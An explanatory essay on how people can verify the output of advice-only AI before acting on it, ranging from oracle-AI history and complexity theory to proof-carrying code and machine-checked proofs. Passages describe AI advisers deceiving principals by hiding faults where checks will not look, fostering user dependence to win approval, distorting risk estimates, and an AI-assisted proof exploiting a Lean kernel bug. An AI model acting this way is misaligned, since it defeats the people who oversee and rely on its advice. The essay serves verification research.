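# Verifying the work of an advice-only AI before people act on it

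## Advice-only AI and the decision to act on its output

An advice-only AI answers questions and proposes plans, designs, proofs or code, but cannot act on them itself. A person or an organisation reads the output and decides whether to act on it. Researchers working on verification study how to set up this decision so that people act on correct advice and reject incorrect advice, even when the AI is more capable than they are and may be mistaken or dishonest.

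Suppose an electricity company uses an AI to improve the software that controls its part of the grid. The AI proposes a patch that changes how the software reroutes power after a line fails, and an engineer must approve the patch before it is installed. The AI is the *adviser*, and the engineer, acting for the company, is the *principal*. "This patch is good" is too vague to test, so the company examines a narrower *claim*, that after any single line fails, the patched software keeps every remaining line below its rated load. A *check* is a defined procedure, run by a person or a program, that returns pass or fail on a claim. Here, the check might simulate the failure of each line in turn. Passing a patch for which the claim is false is a *false acceptance*, and it may lead to a city blackout in the next storm. Failing a patch for which the claim is true is a *false rejection*, which can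 also do harm because the old software stays in service with whatever fault the patch would have repaired.

The case is hypothetical, but grid operators already take AI advice on less sensitive matters. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro describes a system that the software vendor OATI built with California's grid operator to review requests to take equipment out of service. Analysts need about 40 combined hours to review a day's requests. The AI reviews more than 500 in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers keep the final authority. This account comes from the vendor and includes the time saved but not error rates. Reviewers would lose that time if they repeated the whole analysis, but they need to repeat some of it for their authority to be more than a formality.

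*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC (announced in NSA, 2025), accepts AI recommendations as support for operators of critical infrastructure. But the agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because these models fabricate plausible falsehoods. Such falsehoods are as much a problem for advice as for decisions.

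### Where the idea comes from

The proposal grew out of worries about AI systems far more capable than people. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and examined ways of controlling it. According to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, Nick Bostrom had suggested the name, and the 2012 paper concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that is free to act. The hope is that the person keeps the power to act and can reject an answer that looks wrong.

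Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that an oracle (an advice-only AI) would still pursue goals. According to LessWrong's summary of his argument, a system that arrives at correct beliefs must select them from a vast number of incorrect ones. This selection is optimisation, and more computing power would help with it, so the oracle has a use for resources outside the environment it is confined to. The last step is weak because a search over possible answers need not be a search over ways of changing the world. Whether a given system searches only over answers depends on how its developers trained it.

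In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services with bounded tasks, and asked whether competition would force people to hand their decisions over to those services. It may in missile defence or high-frequency trading, where speed decides the outcome. Strategic decisions leave more time, and Drexler argued that people can keep the choice and still get the benefit, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Even in a hurry, a decision maker could pick by instinct from a menu of "presumably excellent options". The argument depends on the options being excellent, which someone has to establish, and the person choosing may be unable to tell.

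### Why withholding execution is not enough

A patch with a hidden fault does the same damage whether the AI or an engineer installs it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even if confinement were perfect and the AI could affect the world only through its answers, a sufficiently skilled system could use those answers to trick or persuade its controllers. Drexler likewise accepts that the line between oracle and agent blurs, because clients act on what they read. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a case in which the line disappears. A user keeps asking an AI what to do to achieve some goal, follows the advice, and feeds the results back. The loop as a whole is then an agent, and the user merely carries out its actions.

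An answer can also change what it describes. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists this effect, called performativity, among the fundamental problems of oracle predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a toy example in which a company's profit equals 70% of what it would have been without a forecast plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast makes 7.8 if a forecast of 6 is published. Only a forecast of 10.5 comes true once published. An adviser rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore do best to announce 10.5, and the announcement would cause the company to make that profit.

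The usual reply is that people remain free to ignore the advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, built a mathematical model of what that freedom is worth over a long relationship. In each round the person does what the AI's message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After the round, reliance moves to

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

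where η is how strongly the message builds dependence and δ is how fast dependence fades. The AI's reward is the user's approval, which rises with reliance. The AI can give the most helpful answer, which builds no dependence, or a slightly less helpful one that does. The less helpful answer loses some approval now and gains a little in every later round, so it pays only if the relationship lasts.

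In Oberman's worked example, each dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 and removes 1% of the person's remaining independence. Approval is 1 higher under total reliance than under none, dependence does not fade, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. If the AI's influence resets to zero after every 15 rounds, its best policy is never to build dependence, but if it resets after every 16, the AI does better by building some. If the relationship never ends, Oberman's formulas imply that the AI does best by building dependence for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the person's behaviour follows its messages.

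Oberman calls the reliance equation a caricature, and the model leaves out people who read advice and form a different plan. It does expose a gap in safeguards that examine one message at a time, since a message can build reliance even when it recommends exactly what the person would have done anyway. An engineer who has approved forty good patches may read the next one less closely. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of this kind of overreliance, in which operators miss safety-critical information because the AI missed it. A program that simulates line failures checks every patch equally thoroughly, regardless of how many earlier ones were good.

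### Error, misunderstanding and deception

Advice can go wrong for several reasons. The adviser may make an error, such as writing a patch that overlooks a line the company added last year. It may misunderstand a request for fewer blackouts and write a patch that replaces ten small blackouts with one enormous one. Or it may deceive the engineer by writing a patch that works in every simulation the engineer is likely to run but fails in conditions the simulations leave out.

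An advice-only AI can deceive people without malice. Drexler observes that an adviser optimised to produce results is also optimised to get its advice accepted, because advice that nobody follows produces no results. Such an adviser can be expected to distort its estimates of costs and risks until the client agrees.

A deceptive adviser, unlike an accidental fault, can target the weak points of the check. Suppose the engineer simulates 100 of a very large number of possible scenarios. An accidental fault that shows up in 5% of all scenarios escapes a random sample of 100 about 0.6% of the time. A deceptive adviser that can predict which 100 the engineer will choose can put the fault elsewhere and escape detection every time. The engineer can remove that certainty by drawing the scenarios at random after the adviser has submitted the patch. But the adviser can still make the fault rare, and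 a fault that appears in one scenario in a thousand escapes a sample of 100 about 90% of the time.

A mechanism that protects against deception also protects against error. If a check rarely accepts even the worst patch anyone could submit, it rarely accepts an accidentally faulty one, because a deceiver could have submitted that patch too. Armstrong and O'Rourke defend their pessimistic assumptions in the same way, arguing that a solution for the hardest case gives assurance in the easy ones. Such a mechanism also protects against misunderstandings, provided the claim expresses what the company wants. If the claim itself contains the misunderstanding, a patch written in good faith can pass a properly run check and still do the wrong thing.

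The engineer can no longer count the adviser's good record or its fluent explanation as evidence, has to run far more simulations, and will refuse some good patches only because nobody can check them. Nobody would accept this considerable burden for help with the wording of an email, but for software that can black out a city, it may be small compared with the harm it could prevent.

### Choosing the rules

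Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to choose the rules of an interaction so that the result is good even though the participants have private information and their own interests. For advice, the rules determine what the adviser must submit, who checks it, and what the adviser gains or loses by the result. The principal may never know as much as the adviser, but can decide which outputs to reward.

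A small change to an adviser's rules can reduce its incentive to oversell its advice. Let *p* be the probability that the engineer accepts the patch and *v* the expected value of the result if the company installs it, counting a refusal as zero. An adviser rewarded for results maximises *p* × *v*, and can raise *p* by making the patch look safer than it is. Drexler suggests optimising advice for *v* alone, so that the adviser gains nothing by raising *p*. This needs some care in practice. If engineers approve patches mostly on quiet nights, the results after approval make the patch look better than it is, and an adviser gains by influencing when people approve. Drexler worries instead that developers who compete for users will favour appealing advice regardless of its value. Armstrong and O'Rourke's two safe designs also change the adviser's rules, by rewarding an oracle only when nobody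 reads its answer or by confining it to a short list of answers.

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) divides paid advice into three stages: advisers report, the principal decides, and the institution evaluates and pays. A report is meant to influence the decision, but it "must not write its own answer key". In the grid case, the AI may supply the patch and every argument for it, but if it also writes the tests the company uses to judge the patch, a pass means very little. This mistake is easy to make because a single prompt to a language model can run all three stages at once.

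### Checking the output or trusting the system

People often accept an answer without examining it because they trust its source. Some AI research aims to build systems that merit this trust. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates how probable statements are without favoring any consequence of its estimates. Its training data record most written sources as claims that somebody made, separate from facts. The consequences of its deployed predictions never feed back into its training. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. So far, the method for labelling the data is a set of requirements rather than a finished algorithm.

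Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes, even if all its assumptions hold. By contrast, an engineer who checks the output by simulating every single-line failure has the same grounds for believing the claim whether the patch came from an honest AI, a scheming one or a program that strings commands together at random. *AI Safety* (2026) treats a more trustworthy predictor and independent verification as complementary parts of one system. From here on, verifying advice means checking the output.

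Theorists describe the quality of a check by its *soundness* and *completeness*. Soundness is an upper limit on the false-acceptance rate, the probability that the check accepts a false claim, and it has to hold whatever the adviser does. Completeness is a lower limit on the true-acceptance rate, the probability that the check accepts a true claim from an honest adviser. It assumes cooperation because no procedure can make a dishonest adviser present a true claim properly. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since an engineer who refuses every patch has perfect soundness and one who approves every patch has perfect completeness.

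Requiring a claim to pass a check several times can make it less likely that a false claim is accepted, but more likely that a true one is rejected. If the check makes fresh random choices on each run and accepts a false claim half the time, that claim will pass twenty runs in a row less than once in a million tries. A true claim that passes each run 99% of the time will pass all twenty only 82% of the time.

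These figures assume that the check works. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean what people take it to mean. For the patch, it includes the simulator, the map of the grid that the simulator loads, the wording of the claim, and the company's procedure for making sure it installs the version it tested. A fault in any of these can defeat the check even if the adviser is honest. Repeating the check does not help, because if the map leaves out a line, for example, all twenty runs will leave it out.

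## Which tasks can be checked, and at what cost

In *Automation and Validation*, the mathematician John D. Cook observes that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, as long as its users can identify the other 10%. Whether they can depends on the task. For some tasks, they can check an answer in a split second even though finding it would take longer than anyone could wait, while for others no check exists.

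### Answers that are cheap to check

Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) that recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible. But anyone who receives the primes can multiply them in a split second and compare the result with the original product.

Scheduling is similar. Suppose the electricity company must take 100 lines out of service for maintenance, each in either the first or the second week of May, under rules such as "lines 4, 9 and 17 must not all be out in the same week". There are 2^100 possible schedules, or about 10^30. Good software solves many problems of this size, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. However, a simple program can check the adviser's proposed schedule against each rule and report any violations. Logicians call this kind of problem satisfiability, which means choosing true or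 false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds.

Both problems belong to the class that complexity theorists call NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, which is extra material that makes the answer easier to check than to work out afresh. A computer must be able to check the certificate in a reasonable number of steps, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For the question "does a conflict-free schedule exist?", the certificate is such a schedule.

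Some calculations have a quick check that needs no certificate. Engineers often multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two tables A and B with n rows and n columns. If an adviser supplies a table C and claims that AB = C, a test devised by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds takes only about n² steps. The checker draws a random column r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If the claim is true, the two always agree.

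Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the adviser's C has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

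The wrong product passes half the time, and no wrong product of any size passes more often. If C is wrong, the table of differences AB − C contains a nonzero number d. The test adds up the entries in d's row wherever r has a 1, and C can pass only if that sum is zero. One entry of r decides whether d is included. Changing only that entry changes the sum by d, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the entry's two values.

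The probability that a wrong product passes k runs, each with a fresh random column, is at most 2^−k. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes about a trillion multiplications. Twenty runs of the test take about six billion, or 0.6% as many, and bring the false-acceptance rate below one in a million. As with the engineer's random scenarios, the checker must draw r only after the adviser has submitted C. An adviser who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any error in the second column undetected.

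Some calculations take about as much work to check as to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. Addition is nearly as fast as reading the digits, so checking the sum can't be much faster. Wei also points out that people can make a check easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases can replace hours of reading code. Someone has to prepare the key or the tests, so this is most useful when the adviser will attempt the same problem many times.

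### What no general checker can do

Nobody can write the program the company would like, one that reads any patch and always reports correctly whether the patch will behave safely. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

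The proof starts from the fact that no procedure can decide, for every program M and input x, whether M eventually stops when run on x (the halting problem). Suppose a procedure D could decide a property of behaviour, such as "outputs 0 for every input". A program that runs forever without any output lacks this property, and it is easy to write a program G that has it. To find out whether M stops on x, we could build a program T that runs M on x, discards the result, and then runs G on T's own input.

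If M stops, T behaves exactly like G and has the property. If M never stops, T never outputs anything and lacks the property. Applying D to T would therefore solve the halting problem, so D cannot exist. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

The theorem rules out any single procedure that answers correctly for every program. It does not rule out a proof that a particular patch is safe, a checker that may answer "don't know", or a checker that accepts only programs of a simple form. A commenter under John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) mentions that a program with no loops or recursive calls always stops. Another notes that many websites accept a simpler format such as Markdown from users instead of raw HTML, because harmful HTML is hard to recognise.

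The company can also require a proof of safety with each patch. The adviser has to find the proof, which the company can then check mechanically with a proof assistant, a program that routinely checks formal proofs step by step. However, the company will refuse some safe patches because they arrive without a proof.

Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. The computer that controls a grid has a fixed amount, so a checker could in principle go through every state the machine might reach. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far too many to check one by one.

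### "This plan works" and "no plan is better"

An engineer can check that a round trip visits 30 substations in under 400 kilometres by adding up 30 distances. Checking that no round trip is shorter means ruling out about 4 × 10^30 alternatives. A single shorter trip would disprove that claim, but if the claim is true, theorists know of no form of proof that is short in every case. If all true claims of this kind had short proofs, NP would equal co-NP (the class of questions in which every "no" has a short proof), which most theorists doubt. For 30 substations, good software can settle the question by ruling out whole families of trips at once, but on larger problems the record of such a search can become enormous.

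Some claims that no plan is better do have short certificates. Suppose a storm leaves the company with four crew-days of labour and two spare transformers. Replacing a transformer takes one crew-day and restores 3 megawatts, while repairing a line takes one crew-day and restores 2. The adviser proposes two of each, which restores 10 megawatts, and claims that no plan restores more. If x is the number of replacements and y the number of repairs, then the limits are

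x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 2.

Doubling the labour limit and adding the transformer limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10, where 3x + 2y is the number of megawatts restored. The certificate is the pair of multipliers 2 and 1, which an engineer can check in a few seconds without considering any other plan. Suitable multipliers exist whenever the goal and the limits are linear, a best plan exists, and fractions are allowed. When a plan must use whole numbers, they may not exist. The adviser may still be able to prove a weaker claim, such as that no round trip is more than 2% shorter than the one it proposes, and that is often all the company needs.

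"This patch has no dangerous fault" is also a claim about every case. On a grid with 5,000 lines, simulating every single-line failure takes 5,000 runs, but simulating every combination of three failures takes about 21 billion, which would take 660 years at one second each. A plan that has to survive an opponent can be even harder to check, because the company needs a reply to every move the opponent could make, then to every move after that.

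Mathematicians have not settled whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, without a certificate, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. If P equals NP, and the method is fast enough to use, the company could find its own maintenance schedules and check directly that no shorter round trip exists. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, no method for finding a schedule is fast in every case, even though a proposed schedule can be checked quickly.

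Neither result would settle how hard the typical schedule is or help with a claim that nobody can state precisely. Neither would affect the savings from Freivalds' test, because n² and n³ are both fixed powers.

### The dispute over whether checking is easier than doing

How far people can delegate work to AI depends partly on how often real tasks resemble the maintenance schedule. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed Eliezer Yudkowsky's apparent view that people could not verify the most important work an AI might propose, such as contributions to AI safety. Christiano wrote that in practical research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He appealed to experience for this claim, which is part of a list he presented mostly without argument.

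Wei gives examples of tasks that take less time to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. A team of engineers needs years to write a website like Instagram, but according to Wei any layperson can quickly verify that it works. Wei also accepts that some tasks take longer to check than to do. For example, checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it.

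The sudoku example supports Christiano's position better than the website example does. A layperson can quickly check that photographs load and messages arrive, but cannot see whether a stranger could read the messages. This check shows much less than that the website works properly.

Wentworth argued that people think verification is easier than generation because they look only at problems whose solutions are easy to check. Verification is easier for problems in NP, but this is expected because NP is defined by solutions that can be checked efficiently. Wentworth gave the halting problem as a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it stops.

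One commenter replied that a person who delegates work need not judge every possible submission. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Similarly, you can send back any program that does not obviously stop. This works when the adviser can produce a clearer solution, but it means rejecting the best available solution when the principal cannot follow it.

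Another commenter gave a cleaner counterexample. It is easy to multiply two primes, but hard to tell whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes. However, whoever made the number knows the primes and can supply them, which makes the check trivial. Whether verification is easier than generation therefore depends on what the adviser has to submit. A principal can check an answer much more easily if they can demand a certificate with it, such as the two primes in this example.

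Wentworth's argument is stronger when a single overlooked flaw ruins a design and no certificate covers every flaw. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. Without review, the machine works 37% of the time. A reviewer who catches 90% of the flaws and has them repaired raises this to 90%. The review is well worth doing, as Christiano's position implies, but one machine in ten still fails. A dishonest adviser that knew which flaws the reviewer would miss could make every machine fail by including one of them.

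The commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch every mistake. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Another replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to delegate work to AI. Whether it is enough depends on the harm done by accepting bad work, which is greater for a blackout the company cannot undo than for a bad paper the journal can correct.

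A second AI can help by pointing out flaws. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming a bug someone has shown you is much easier than finding it yourself. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and a commenter under Wentworth's post reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. But fixing every reported bug does not establish that none remain. It is good evidence only if the second AI would probably have found and reported any serious bug, which has to be shown separately.

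In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extended the argument to ordinary purchases. Wentworth claimed that most things in the house, from the refrigerator to the flip-flops, probably have defects that would have been worth paying to remove, and that manufacturers have little reason to fix them because buyers don't know what to look for. A commenter replied that looking into popular products more often reveals clever features than hidden defects. Neither supported their claim with a systematic sample of products.

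People often delegate successfully, and a refrigerator that keeps food cold has passed an important check even if a better refrigerator was possible. Christiano's generalisation is most plausible when the person delegating wants something that clearly works, can reject whatever is unclear, and can tolerate an occasional mistake. It fails for many claims that something has no flaw, which are the claims that matter most before an irreversible action.

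### Advice without an agreed standard

A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post pointed out that nobody can write down a procedure that would answer "which refrigerator is best for me?", even with unlimited computing power, because people do not understand their own long-term values well enough. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best would not help, because the buyer could follow each step and still not know whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct.

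For other advice, the standard is clear but the result comes too late. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. Even then, the result may be hard to interpret. A commenter on the refrigerator question imagines a product that works only if all 100 people building it do their parts correctly. If it fails, someone who made one connector may never learn whether the connector was at fault. If the company builds a new power line because its adviser forecast a profit over 30 years, it will never see how those 30 years would have gone without the line.

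People can sometimes replace such a claim with one that they can check, but the new claim may leave out what mattered. Cook looked into collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone programme. The formally verified software was guaranteed to work if, for example, two objects flew at constant velocity and at the same altitude. Cook remarks that nobody would need collision avoidance if flights were that predictable.

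Some AI safety research tasks are easier to check than others. The speaker in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is optimistic about automating the parts that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and hopes to use the results to automate the more conceptual parts. The conceptual parts depend on judgments about which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models make these judgments the way experienced researchers do.

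Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. Each researcher scored alone, discussed disagreements with a partner, and revised the scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

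The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark on 60% of the 92 pairs. Scores drawn from other researchers agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time. Every model except Fable 5 was within the range that guessing could produce, and the lowest scored about 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs typically gives scores that vary by about 5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. More computation helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

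Factors unrelated to the quality of the research caused some of the models' mistakes. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

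The 77% agreement rate among researchers describes unusually clear cases. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. After discussion, agreement across all confidence levels was 49%. It reached 68% only among judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence, and 77% only after a further selection of pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the benchmark measures agreement with researchers and cannot show whether they were right.

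Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took the top score in November 2026 on TasteVal, a different benchmark of research taste. He adds that TasteVal may be more about designing experiments and that leaked material may have affected the score.

Judging an AI's work by its presentation is a poor substitute for checking it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with what the same fields published in 2026. Experts reviewed a set without knowing which came from AI, and the AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. The comparison somewhat favours the human ideas, because it included only those that were published. But a reader who judged by presentation would have missed most of the difference.

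The table below begins with the advice whose checks take the fewest resources and are the most conclusive. Interactive proof protocols, in which the checker questions the adviser, can reduce the resources needed to check some difficult claims, but they have a proven limit when the questions require human judgment.

| Kind of advice | Example of a claim | Check available | What can still be wrong after a pass |
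|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that satisfies listed conditions | This schedule breaks none of the rules | Go through the rules | The list of rules |
| A large calculation | C is the product of A and B | Freivalds' test | The numbers in A and B; a wrong C also passes k runs with probability up to 2^−k |
| A best plan with a certificate | No plan restores more than 10 megawatts | Combine the limits using the supplied multipliers | The stated limits |
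| A program with a proof | This patch never overloads a line | Check the proof by machine | The definition of "overload" and the model of the grid |
| A program or design without a proof | This website is secure | Run tests, review the code, look for attacks | Any flaw that the tests and reviewers missed |
| A forecast of distant results | This diet improves health | Run a trial, or wait | The explanation of the result, or its application to other people |
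| A judgment without an agreed standard | This research proposal is the better one | Ask several experts | The experts' shared opinion |

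## Proofs a computer can check, and AI-generated code that comes with them

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed a way for computers that run programs from strangers to demand a proof of safety with each program. They named it *proof-carrying code*. One of their cases was an operating system that lets users load small programs into its core to filter network traffic, where a single faulty program can crash the whole machine.

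### How proof-carrying code works

The receiver wants to run a program safely and has no reason to trust the producer who wrote it. They proceed as follows:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, a precise list of what programs must not do, such as read memory that belongs to another program.
2. The producer sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver's software goes through the program and writes down a formula that guarantees, if true, that the program obeys the policy. This formula is the *verification condition*.
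4. A small checker goes through the proof. It accepts if every step follows from the rules of logic and the proof ends in the verification condition. Otherwise it refuses.

The receiver derives the formula from the program it is about to run, so the producer cannot pass off a proof about a different program. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula changes too and the old proof will usually fail, but if it still works, the altered program is also safe.

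As with any check of the output itself, the producer's skill and honesty do not matter. The checker only has to follow the proof, even if finding it took months. Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the checker never has to judge a program that arrives without a proof. People still have to trust the policy, the software that writes the formula, the checker, and the machine that runs them, but nothing else.

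### A small proof, worked through

After a blackout, the electricity company reconnects districts one at a time and must not connect more demand than it can supply. Suppose the adviser submits this program:

```
total = 0
for each district:
    if total + demand ≤ capacity:
        connect the district
        total = total + demand
```

The *precondition* is what the program may assume when it starts, which here is that no district is connected and the capacity is not negative. The *postcondition* is what must be true when the program finishes, which here is that the connected districts' combined demand does not exceed the capacity.

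Nobody can run the program on every possible list of districts. The proof relies instead on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass through the loop and remains true after every pass. A suitable invariant is that `total` equals the combined demand of the connected districts and is at most the capacity. The proof has three parts:

- Before the first pass, no district is connected and `total` is 0. Since the capacity is not negative, the invariant is true.
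- Suppose the invariant is true before some pass. If the program skips the district, nothing changes. If it connects the district, `total` and the combined demand grow by the same amount, and the program has just tested that the new total is within the capacity.
- When the loop ends, the invariant is still true, and the postcondition follows from it.

These few lines cover lists of districts of any length. Each statement that needs a proof is called a *proof obligation*, and a program that proves one *discharges* it. Finding the invariant is often the hard part, and the adviser can do it.

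The proof treats numbers as if they could be any size. Suppose the largest number the computer can store is 32,767, and anything larger wraps round to a negative number. The capacity is 30,000 and two districts need 20,000 each. After connecting the first district, the program adds 20,000 to 20,000, gets −25,536, which is below the capacity, and connects the second. Verifiers for real code therefore require a proof that no sum leaves the permitted range. The adviser can provide one by changing the test to `demand ≤ capacity − total`, but only with a new precondition that no demand is negative, which a district would violate if its solar panels fed power back into the grid.

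A program that never connects anyone also satisfies the postcondition, so its proof would be valid even though the city would have no power.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. At one line per second, reading it would take more than six months without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

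People still had to check that the proof proved the right statement. Lean can confirm that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is, for example, the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write down a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it.

The actual Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* and returns another. It states that wherever the function is zero, the real part of *s* is 1/2, except for the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version also excludes that point.

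*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. The proof therefore had to fit a statement that other people had written before anyone knew what the proof would look like. To check this, the community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matched it exactly.

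The axioms also needed checking, because a Lean proof can declare new ones, and a worthless proof could declare its conclusion as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and gaps in an unfinished proof show up in the same list. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

Finally, the checking program itself has to work. Lean accepts a proof only if a small component, the *kernel*, accepts it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a bug that let the kernel accept a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the bug could have been used to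 "prove" anything. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

People who worry about the kernel can also run a second, independently written checker. But the Collatz disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of an unrelated bug already fixed in the current version. Two checkers with different bugs protect well against accidents, but a producer that searches for bugs can get past both if it finds a bug in each that the same proof can exploit. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to, but AI models have become very good at finding such bugs.

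Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Assuming ordinary set theory is consistent, the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause a wrong verdict, so Breitner also used AI to translate the checker into Rust, another programming language. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same bug.

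Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker, but nanoda, which Chris Bailey developed independently, also accepted the full proof. According to Sutherland's log, nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche had neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it did not support one kind of definition used in it.

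Building a Lean library can run any code its author put in it, including code that tampers with the checkers. For this reason, *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of The Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. It recommends building them in a sealed environment and checking an exported copy that contains no code to run. The community checked such a copy of the Riemann proof, and dozens of people produced the same copy on their own machines.

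Other AI-generated mathematics has had less scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post that supplied the criteria for the Riemann proof, describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. About 45% came with some Lean code, but in many cases nobody had systematically run the necessary tests. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

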